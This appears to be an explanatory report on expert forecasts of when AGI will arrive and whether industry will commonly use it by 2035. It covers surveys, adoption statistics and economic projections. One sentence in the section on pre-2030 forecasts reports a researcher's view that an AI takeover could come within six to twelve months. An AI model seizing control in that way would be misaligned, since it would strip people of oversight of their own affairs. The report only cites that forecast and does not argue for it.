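# Will AGI be a common industrial tool by the mid-2030s? Expert predictions and their track record

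## What would it mean for AGI to be a common industrial tool by the mid-2030s?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Experts disagree about when such a system will exist, and since September 2026 some have argued that one already does. Some experts expect AGI to arrive and spread fast enough to be a common industrial tool by about 2035, which factories and haulage companies would use as routinely as they use accounting software today.

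That prediction depends on an arrival date and an adoption lag. The arrival date is the year in which AGI, by a stated definition, first exists and customers can buy or use it. The adoption lag is the number of years between that date and common industrial use. If AGI arrives in 2030 and industry takes eight years to adopt it, common use comes in 2038. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" would then be right, but the prediction of common use by 2035 would still be wrong. To meet the 2035 date, the lag can be at most five years if AGI arrives in 2030, or two years if it arrives in 2033.

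### Three definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the April and May 2026 survey, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that such a system exists, so the forecast is strictly about the panel's future majority opinion.

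AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, uses two other terms in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor exists when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both terms, the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury.

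By definition, the two AI Impacts terms describe nearly the same event, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Possible explanations include a framing effect and the order of the questions. People who dated full automation had first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of whichever job they thought would be automated last. Since the answers to such similar questions can differ this much, a date for "human-level AI" means little without the question that was asked.

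*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly describes the 2116 estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents were told to leave deployment out, so neither date includes the time adoption would take, and that time has to be added to both to forecast industrial use.

For industry, the largest difference between the definitions is whether they include physical work. A system could meet the LEAP definition without being able to weld a pipe or wire a house. It could still do valuable work, such as scheduling a plant's production, designing its parts and handling its purchasing, but much of what industry pays for is done by hand or by machines that people set up and repair. HLMI includes this physical work, so it is a much harder target.

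Cost matters almost as much. A system that cost five times as much as a worker would count as AGI under the LEAP definition, but few plant managers would buy it unless they couldn't find skilled people. Under that definition, part of the adoption lag is the wait for a lower price. HLMI has to be cheaper than people from the start, so it would arrive later but probably spread faster. The LEAP definition is the closest of the three to the ordinary sense of AGI, and it at least requires a product to be for sale.

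### Which firms, and how many of them

"Industry" here means manufacturing, energy, construction and transport, not business in general. The definition changes the adoption figures a good deal, because AI use is heaviest in offices. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026, compared with 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same national survey, ranks agriculture, transportation and construction among the sectors that use AI least, and manufacturing in the lower half.

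"Common" is just as hard to define. It could be measured by the number of firms that use a technology, the number of workers who use it, or the hours of work in which they use it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve, compared surveys that count firms with surveys that count workers. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measure hours in a survey of working-age adults. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the survey's results for all workers, and the economists' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* gives the series for production (factory-type) occupations.

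| What is counted | All US sectors | Manufacturing or production jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using any AI, late 2025 | 18% | about 12% | Allen |
| Workers using generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% | about 40% | Allen |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% | 4.6% | FRED Blog; Bick and colleagues |

The two manufacturing figures in the upper rows are calculated from changes that Allen reports. The share of firms rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, when the Census Bureau broadened its question, which implies about 12%. The share of workers rose by 14.5 points, or 58%, over a year, which implies about 40%. The figure for production hours is rough because it has fluctuated between 3.7% and 5.7% since mid-2025.

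So at the end of 2025, AI was either common or fairly unusual in American manufacturing, depending on what was counted. Most of the disagreement comes from firm size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ 27% of the workforce. The 0.9% with 250 or more employees employ 56%. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) charted the Census data to early October 2026 and put AI use at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees.

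A firm that uses AI may use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The Census working paper similarly found that 57% of the firms that use AI apply it in three or fewer business functions.

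The working threshold in this report is 30% of industrial firms using AGI in regular production. That is well beyond pilots and early enthusiasts, and researchers have used the same threshold to score older technology forecasts. "Regular production" means the ongoing work that goes into what a firm sells, so a construction company whose office manager drafts emails with a chatbot would not count.

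Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about something close to this, whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI in any business function, a change that raised the manufacturing figure from about 5% to about 12%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports from the Census data that, under the broader wording, 24.6% of all American businesses used AI in late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. The national figure could pass 30% fairly soon, but that would not settle any question about AGI, because the survey counts AI of every kind.

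A different threshold would shift the date. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. If adoption follows a standard S-curve (the logistic) and takes 20 years to go from 10% of firms to 90%, lowering the threshold from 30% of firms to 10% would bring "common use" forward by about six years, and raising it to 50% would delay it by about four. Changing the unit can matter more. Weighting by employment would make the test easier, since a few large manufacturers could be enough to meet it. Requiring AI in 30% of production work hours would make it much harder, because the present share, which is for today's generative AI, would have to grow more than sixfold.

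### The vocabulary of forecasting

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which the predicted thing happened. In an invented example, ten of forty earlier industrial technologies reached 30% of firms within five years of going on sale. The base rate is then 25%, a sensible starting guess for AGI before considering what is special about it. The forty technologies are the reference class, the set of cases chosen as similar enough to learn from. If the class includes only the twelve that were software, and six of those reached that level, the base rate becomes 50%. A good part of the argument about 2035 is over which reference class AGI belongs in.

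A median forecast is the middle one when the answers are put in order. If five engineers name 2029, 2031, 2036, 2050 and 2090, the median is 2036, and it would still be 2036 if the last answer were 2300. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median year, if that happens, was 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast. AI Impacts instead gets its dates by fitting a probability curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average reaches 50% (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

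Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to each of fifty events is well calibrated if about ten occur. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so whether or not AGI is common in industry at the end of 2035, the result would not refute someone who had given it a 20% chance.

Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions, such as whether a ceasefire will last until June. The superforecasters in LEAP gave a median year of 2047 for AGI, close to the experts' median. It is much less clear whether skill at six-month questions carries over to ten-year questions about factories.

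In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. For example, twenty engineers might estimate when half of all warehouses will use robot pickers and give answers ranging from 2028 to 2060. Each engineer then sees the group's answers and may revise their own. In the second round, the range might shrink to 2032–2045. The engineers would then agree more, but their estimates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

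### What would settle it at the end of 2035

The prediction is true if, on 31 December 2035, a system on sale meets a stated definition of AGI and a representative survey finds that at least 30% of firms in manufacturing, energy, construction and transport use such a system in regular production. If the definition is LEAP's, most of the LEAP panel must agree that the system meets it.

The prediction is false if no system qualifies as AGI by the mid-2030s, or if one does but industrial use is below 30%, even if every bank and law firm subscribes to it.

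Between these outcomes are many cases in which people could disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and some already do. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then stated that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no empirical test is generally accepted. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, but the benchmark's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Anyone who accepts Huang's statement would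 date AGI's arrival to 2026 and question only the lag before common industrial use, while someone who holds out for HLMI may look at the same factories in 2035 and conclude that AGI has not yet arrived.

People could also dispute how to count adoption. If 22% of industrial firms use AGI and those firms employ 45% of industrial workers, the prediction fails by the threshold used here, but many people would reasonably call the technology common.

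Official statistics may not settle this, because their terms are changing too. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", a word that usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The Census Bureau has therefore asked businesses since 19 October whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and according to Willison its examples include customer-service agents and pricing software. We would learn almost nothing about AGI from a finding in 2035 that 60% of manufacturers use SI. A useful survey would have to ask which tasks the system does and how well it does them compared with the people who did them before.

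## When do experts now expect AGI to exist?

Expert forecasts since 2023 put the arrival of AGI anywhere from 2027 to the twenty-second century. The earliest dates come mostly from people who build the most advanced AI systems or follow them closely, and several of them moved their dates forward in November 2026. AI researchers in general and broader panels of experts give later dates. The forecasts differ partly because experts disagree about AI and partly because they answered questions that defined AGI differently and requested the date in different ways.

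### AI researchers

AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. Its *FAQ* on the method reports further surveys in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare the predicted dates.

Expert forecasts barely moved between 2016 and 2022. The 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061, and the 2022 survey gave 2060. Then ChatGPT came out, and in the 2023 survey the date was 2047 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint). The date for full automation of labor also became earlier, moving from 2164 to 2116. A forecast that shifts by thirteen years in one year depends heavily on recent news about AI, and there has been a great deal of it since the October 2023 survey.

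The researchers also disagreed widely. Adamczewski (2024) examined their individual answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* For the year by which HLMI was 50% likely, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years ahead, or from 2030 to 2073. For full automation, they ranged from 20 to 200 years ahead. A good reason to use medians is that a few very large answers raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years.

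The form of the question also shifted the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI by two decades. Half of the respondents received a probability and supplied a year ("when will this be 50% likely?"), and their median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, or 2043. The other half received a year and supplied a probability ("how likely is this within 20 years?"). Their median answer was only a 30% chance within 20 years, reaching 50% at 40 years, or 2063.

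The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation looks like a larger effect of the same sort. The answers about a single occupation are just as hard to reconcile. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Yet the median answer for HLMI within ten years, also 2033, was 10%. HLMI can't be more likely, because machines that can do every task can do AI research. Different respondents answered the two questions, so the group's answers were inconsistent even if no individual's were.

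A plausible explanation is that most AI researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when surveyed. They are experts at building AI systems, which is a different skill from forecasting. If so, any one answer is uncertain by at least a couple of decades. The change in answers between surveys is probably more reliable, since the wording stayed the same.

Adamczewski's remedy was to merge the HLMI and full-automation answers and take the median forecast instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice, but he is much surer that any summary should show the range of opinion. Among the middle half of researchers, estimates of the chance of automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. He also found that other writers had reported the HLMI result far more widely than the full-automation result,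 so the familiar date of 2047 comes from the more optimistic of the two.

In September 2026, AI Impacts published the most recent survey in the series, which dates from December 2024 and covered more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Mathematics may be a special case because proofs are easier to check than most work, so the AGI forecasts aren't necessarily as far off. The error is still a strong reason to give less weight to what researchers expected in 2023.

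### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more recent, and its definition of AGI is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work. In April and May 2026, its experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming AGI does arrive, they put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying each figure by 0.80 gives the plain chance of AGI by that year:

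- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The results are rough because the institute took the median answer to each question separately, and the person in the middle on the first question may not be in the middle on the second.

By this estimate, the panel gives AGI an even chance of existing by the late 2050s, about ten years after the 2047 date for HLMI. The later date is surprising because HLMI includes plumbing and surgery as well as desk work, and the AI Impacts respondents answered two and a half years earlier, when AI was much weaker. The panel's different membership, which includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, may explain part of the gap.

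The panelists were also forecasting their own future majority opinion. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2032 but thinks her colleagues will argue about it until 2037 should answer 2037. She should also lower her 80% if she thinks the panel might never agree. The forecast is therefore likely to be somewhat later than the dates when the panelists themselves expect AGI to arrive, although an overenthusiastic panel could also declare AGI too early. The advantage of this method is that its question will have a definite answer, unlike "does AGI exist?"

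An earlier question about the panel's future opinion led to a dispute. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

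Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had appeared, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster may, for example, predict that a candidate will win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win the election. One of the institute's researchers at first defended the practice as a way to use the panel's collective judgment as the measure of truth. The institute changed its wording in early December 2025 after talking to a blogger known as titotal, who published a full account of the error a few days later. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario.

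The critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario described a good deal of progress, so panelists who expected less had no option that fit. The researcher answered that those panelists could still pick "slow" as the closest match.

The 2026 AGI question doesn't repeat the error, because it asks directly for a probability and a year. The 20% by 2039 is a real probability, but it refers to the outcome of a vote.

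The same experts expect AI to matter enormously even if it falls short of AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with electricity as a technology of the century, and another 35% chance that it will rank higher. The combined 70% compares with about 20% for AGI at nearly the same date. Most of the impact the panel expects therefore comes from systems that don't meet the definition of AGI, and a factory could be using such systems heavily in 2035 without anyone on the panel agreeing that AGI had arrived.

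Superforecasters on the panel expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. The gap was larger, as a share of the expected wait, when the institute asked about a nearer milestone: when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. All of these answers predate the evidence that has since changed the forecasts that put AGI soonest.

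### Forecasts of arrival before 2030

The detailed forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call this top-expert-dominating AI, a system better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. They expect a superhuman AI researcher before that, probably in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

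Three months earlier, in August, the same group had been more cautious, reporting in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

An estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, changed their minds. METR put AI progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, at about twice its historical rate, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that using AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results can speed it up further, so a high figure this early brings all the later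 forecast dates forward.

To get from there to a date, the group used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
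| Exponential extension of the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is limited support for them, because much of the evidence concerns one company. If METR's figure for Anthropic is too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. At the low end of METR's range, progress would be only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI would account for only part of the speedup.

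Lifland and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn of possible modeling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. The speed-ups that staff report may be too optimistic. Most awkwardly, even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Either something very unlikely happened, or the model or METR's estimate is wrong. The group thinks its model was wrong but couldn't establish why, and still used a filtered version of it for the earliest date in the table.

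Much also depends on measuring how useful AI is today, which is harder than it sounds. The group's favorite method in August started from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. It assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (present uplift − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *d* is the number of months that uplift's excess over one takes to double. Kokotajlo's median for present uplift, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, was 2, and he treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound because of a METR study. If *d* is 6, for illustration, uplift that starts at 2 reaches 3 after six months and 5 after a year. Uplift that starts at 1.04 takes about 28 months to reach 2. Two people who agree about the trend could therefore be more than two years apart because they disagree about present uplift.

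The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. That is a substantial assumption, since Lifland and colleagues are themselves calling for the industry to pause or slow its work. A one-in-five chance of an effective pause would lower a 50% forecast to about 40%. Top-expert-dominating AI has to be more capable than LEAP's AGI, which only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional. But a company could build such a system and keep it for its own research, in which case manufacturers couldn't adopt it.

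Other well-known observers moved in the same direction in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks very rapid progress could begin very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. These are individual judgments based on much the same evidence that the AI Futures Project was reacting to, so they add less than independent forecasts would.

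Some forecasters had already predicted early dates, however. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, which asked people to predict AI progress over the coming year, the median date for human-level AI was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That survey defined HLMI as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, so its 2030 and the AI Impacts figure of 2047 refer to different things. It also attracted people who were keen to forecast AI, and they may well expect more of it than most people do. Prediction markets and models based on computing power fall between the two surveys' dates, with central estimates in the 2030s as of early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

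### The laboratories

The heads of the leading AI companies tend to give possible dates without probabilities. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which would be between 2030 and 2035 if he meant 2,000 to 4,000 days. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. By September 2026 OpenAI's president was already speaking of "the AGI era".

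A statement that something "could" happen by a certain year is hard to score, and such expectations help these company leaders raise money. They also see unreleased systems before anyone else. Todd found that company leaders' forecasts for the past 18 months were only a little too early, which is a reason not to dismiss their predictions as salesmanship.

Staff at these companies have similar expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, compared the company's employees with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, versus 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own.

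Both groups of workers could be right. Anthropic's employees do a lot of programming and research, which AI already does well, while many Americans work in driving, construction, nursing or repair. Extrapolating from Anthropic's employees to the whole economy will probably give a date that is too early for most of it. But a survey of the whole workforce is a poor guide to AGI as LEAP defines it, because that definition covers only non-physical tasks.

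### The case for later dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, is a useful critic of the November forecasts because he initially accepted much of the case for them. He wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then became uneasy about what people were inferring from them.

His main objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outdoes experts at everything. The AI Futures Project treats this as one more milestone of AI research, which automated researchers would reach quickly. People with longer timelines usually disagree, because they expect progress to be slowed by the need for things from outside the laboratory, such as data from other fields of work. An automated researcher can run thousands of coding experiments a day and check the results by machine, but to learn how a good site manager handles a late delivery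 and a difficult subcontractor, it may need records that nobody has kept. METR measured the speed of AI research at one company and did not report how well the results carry over to other work. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied the question enough to argue it properly.

He also suspects that experimental compute, the chips a company uses to try out ideas, greatly accelerated Anthropic's progress. If so, some of the speed-up that METR credits to AI came from buying more hardware. Progress would then be less self-reinforcing and depend more on how fast companies can keep adding chips.

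These arguments make AGI in 2027 look less likely, but they don't support any particular later year. Tadepalli's case is compatible with AGI in 2029 or 2045. The objection about data applies most strongly to industrial work, so anyone who accepts it should expect AGI to be useful in software firms well before it is useful on building sites.

In 2023, some researchers expected HLMI to take decades. Of those AI Impacts asked about the next 40 years, at least 15% gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less by 2063, according to Adamczewski.

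Opinion also differs between companies and universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would come next. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the difference, and they don't show which group is better informed. Company researchers see more of the newest systems, but they have chosen to work at firms that are trying to build AGI.

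### The chance of arrival by 2035

Hardly any of these sources gives a probability for 2035 itself, so the missing values in the table below are linearly interpolated between the nearest two dates with figures. Where the line starts from zero, the result is probably a few percentage points too high, because the yearly chance of arrival tends to start low and then rise. The table omits the laboratory heads and Tadepalli because no probabilities from them are available.

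The rows should not be averaged, because they describe different events and the two highest figures come from people with a particular interest in fast AI progress. The survey figures, by contrast, may be too low, since even the newest survey predates the evidence of autumn 2026.

| Source | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | Chance by end of 2035 | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
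| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI, including physical tasks | about 28% | Interpolated: 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Full automation of labor | about 7% | Interpolated: mean answers of 6% within 10 years and 12% within 20, from respondents who received fixed years |
| Adamczewski | October 2023 answers, reanalyzed in 2024 | HLMI and full automation, merged | about 10% | Interpolated: zero in 2023, 20% by 2048 |
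| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI for non-physical work, by majority opinion of the panel | about 14% | Interpolated: zero in spring 2026, 20% by 2039 |
| AI Futures Project, AI Digest survey | 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | more than 50% | Not interpolated: follows from the median of 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | at least 35–65% | Not interpolated: stated for arrival before 2028, if nobody slows AI down |

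## How much industrial use of AI do forecasters expect by 2030 and 2035?

Hardly anyone has published a forecast of how many industrial firms will use AGI by 2030 or 2035. The closest forecasts are about how much people will use generative AI at work, how very capable AI would affect the economy, and how many humanoid robots manufacturers will build. They suggest that ordinary generative AI could be common in industry by 2030, but that general-purpose robots will still be at an early stage in 2035.

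Firms can't use AGI before it exists, so the chance that it is in common industrial use by a given date must be lower than the chance that it has arrived by then. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 14% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, which would put the chance of common industrial use by then below 14%. The AI Futures Project's forecast of AGI in 2027 allows a much higher chance, which would depend mainly on how long firms take to adopt it.

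### Generative AI at work

The most useful forecast of AI use comes from the LEAP panel's first three surveys, in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1% in November 2024. The public's median was 10%. The share had reached 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026, and growth at a constant percentage rate from 4.1% to 18% would put it at about 8% in mid-2027.

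The forecast covers any generative AI in use in 2030, whether or not it resembles AGI. It also measures hours rather than what the AI contributes, so a planner who has a chatbot tidy up an email could count the same as one who has it draw up the week's production schedule.

Estimating industrial use from figures for all American work takes some guesswork. The share of work hours assisted by generative AI in production occupations is now about three-quarters of the national share. If that ratio holds, 18% nationally would mean about 13% in production jobs, so generative AI would still be a minor tool on the factory floor. But about a quarter of American businesses already use AI, even though generative AI assists only 6% of work hours. If those hours triple, the share of industrial firms using AI could plausibly pass 30%.

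The 18% is also the middle of a wide range. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answers.

The panel did forecast physical automation in the transport industry. The median expert predicted that driverless cars would make 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The public predicted 12% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' caution about vehicles is notable because they mostly agreed with the experts on other questions and later gave a slightly earlier date for AGI. Ride-hailing is a narrow example, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed the panel on robotics more broadly.

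The heads of AI companies expect much faster change. In August 2025, Elon Musk endorsed a social media user's prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Musk's companies develop both AI and humanoid robots, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert instead expected white-collar employment to grow more slowly, by 2% by 2030 compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued.

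Businesses also forecast their own use of AI, but only over short periods. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared these forecasts with actual adoption between 2023 and 2026. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then faster, and recently about as fast. Managers' plans are therefore somewhat useful now for predicting adoption over the next few months, but they don't extend to 2035.

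### The economy after rapid AI progress

People who agree on how capable AI will become can still disagree about how fast firms will use it. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses "the alarmed" for people such as Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, who expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. "The patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect gradual change over several decades or longer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects even slower change, arguing that technologies such as electrification and container shipping took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

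Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate views about AI's capabilities from views about their effects. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Each person first forecast the American economy taking everything into account, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also estimated the probability of each scenario.

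In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or integration problems could delay its use. A capability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The rapid scenario is therefore fairly close to HLMI in 2030, and asking respondents what would follow is one of the closest things to asking directly about AGI in industry.

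In the general forecast, the median respondent in every group expected economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical government and private-sector forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Under rapid AI progress, the experts expected growth of around 4%, and the economists alone expected 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that decline, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

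After 20 years, an economy growing at 4% a year would be about a third larger than one growing at 2.5%. Still, 4% is modest for a world in which robots could work in any factory as cheaply as people. The economists' general forecasts were cautious partly because they expected adoption to lag and infrastructure to become a bottleneck, and similar assumptions may explain their caution about the rapid scenario. But we can't infer the share of firms using AI from a growth rate, because AI could be in most factories and raise output only a little, or a few very productive firms could account for most of the growth.

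Estimates based on more ordinary AI progress vary widely too. Karger and colleagues cite a projection that AI will raise American GDP by a total of 1.5% by 2035. They also cite an estimate by OECD economists that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over a decade in the countries most exposed to it, which compounds to a gain of roughly 4% to 14%.

#### What the experts disagree about

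Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. They based this on a variance decomposition, which measures how much each source of disagreement contributes to the spread in forecasts.

In an invented example, four economists each weigh a scenario of rapid AI progress against an ordinary one with 2% growth. Anna and Ben agree that rapid progress would bring 4% growth, but Anna gives it a 10% chance and Ben 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.8%, and they differ by 0.6 percentage points only because they disagree about the pace of AI. Carla and David both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but Carla thinks it would bring 3% growth and David 9%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.4%, and the gap of 1.2 points comes entirely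 from their views on the effects of rapid progress.

Real experts differ on both things at once. A standard way to separate them uses the law of total variance:

Var(*g*) = Var(E[*g* | *s*]) + E[Var(*g* | *s*)]

*g* is growth and *s* is the AI scenario. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first term on the right measures how much the average growth forecast changes from one scenario to another. The second measures how much forecasts vary within a scenario, on average. If the second term is larger, most of the spread would remain even if everyone knew today how fast AI will progress.

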